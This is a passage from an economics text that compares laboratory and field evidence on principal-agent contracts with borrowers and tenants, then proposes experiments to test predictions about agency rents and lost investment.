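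The agents in the laboratory all had the same cost of effort and the same odds, but real borrowers differ, so a change in terms affects only those who were close to indifferent. Suppose the private benefit in the running example varies evenly from 0 to 18 across agents. A bonus of 30 gets half of them to work, and 65 percent of projects succeed. With a bonus of 33, another 5 percent of agents work, but the success rate rises to only 66.5 percent. Although every agent follows the threshold exactly, the lender sees a small, gradual response that a modest sample would miss.

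The sums involved also differed. The discount in the loan experiment averaged 3.5 percentage points a month, which saves at most 140 rand on a median loan of 1,000 rand over four months. The promise of cheap future loans covered a whole year, and according to the lender's records, more than half of its clients normally came back within that time. The promise was probably the larger incentive for many borrowers, which may explain why they responded to it more.

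Fairness is harder to compare between the laboratory and the field. Laboratory players usually see what each side will earn, so a lopsided offer is obvious. A borrower doesn't know how much the lender makes on the loan, and a tenant may consider half the crop a normal rent. People may accept terms in a market that they would reject in a laboratory, but the field studies described here weren't designed to test this.

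The setting also affects whether people keep promises. Students who make a promise to a partner in a personal message often keep it, even though nothing enforces it. Every loan contract also contains a promise to repay, yet about 15 percent of the South African lender's repeat borrowers defaulted. Some surely couldn't pay, but others may have felt less guilty about letting down a company that charges 200 percent a year.

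### Predictions that still need a test

The experiments support the incentive condition well, but they barely test the central prediction about lost investment. The theory predicts that when the agent has no money, each additional unit of temptation lowers the principal's surplus by p_H/Δp, until the principal gives up a project that is still worth doing. None of these studies varies the temptation while holding the project's value fixed, so none can measure this rate.

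If shirking in the Cologne experiment succeeded one time in three instead of never, the principal would have to leave the agent a rent however the bargaining went. The smallest bonus that would induce work would be 8. The rules already set a minimum of 4 for pay after failure, so a working agent would get at least 6.67 on average, or 1.67 more than by refusing.

The running example would make an even cleaner test. Principals would decide whether to invest 60 with an agent who can't lose money, and the experimenter would set B at 3, 6 or 9 for different pairs. If principals offer the cheapest contract that induces the good action, they should earn 12 when B is 3, earn 4 when B is 6, and refuse to invest when B is 9. A control group in which the principal can enforce the good action should invest every time.

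The pairs with B = 6 would be the most informative. A principal who only wants to avoid a loss should invest, because she would still gain 4. One who follows Keser and Willinger's third rule should refuse, because the agent would get 16. If many principals refused at B = 6 but invested at B = 3, then some of the lost investment that economists attribute to the agency rent would be due to principals' objections to how the gain is divided.

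The threshold for the agent's own money could be tested in the same way. With B = 9, a stake of 3 should leave the project unfunded and a stake of 5 should get it started, and the principal's gain should keep rising as the stake grows to 24. Keser and Willinger's second rule gives a reason to doubt that the gain would keep rising that far, since an agent who puts in 24 loses all of it one time in five. Principals may be unwilling to ask for that much, and agents may be unwilling to pay it.
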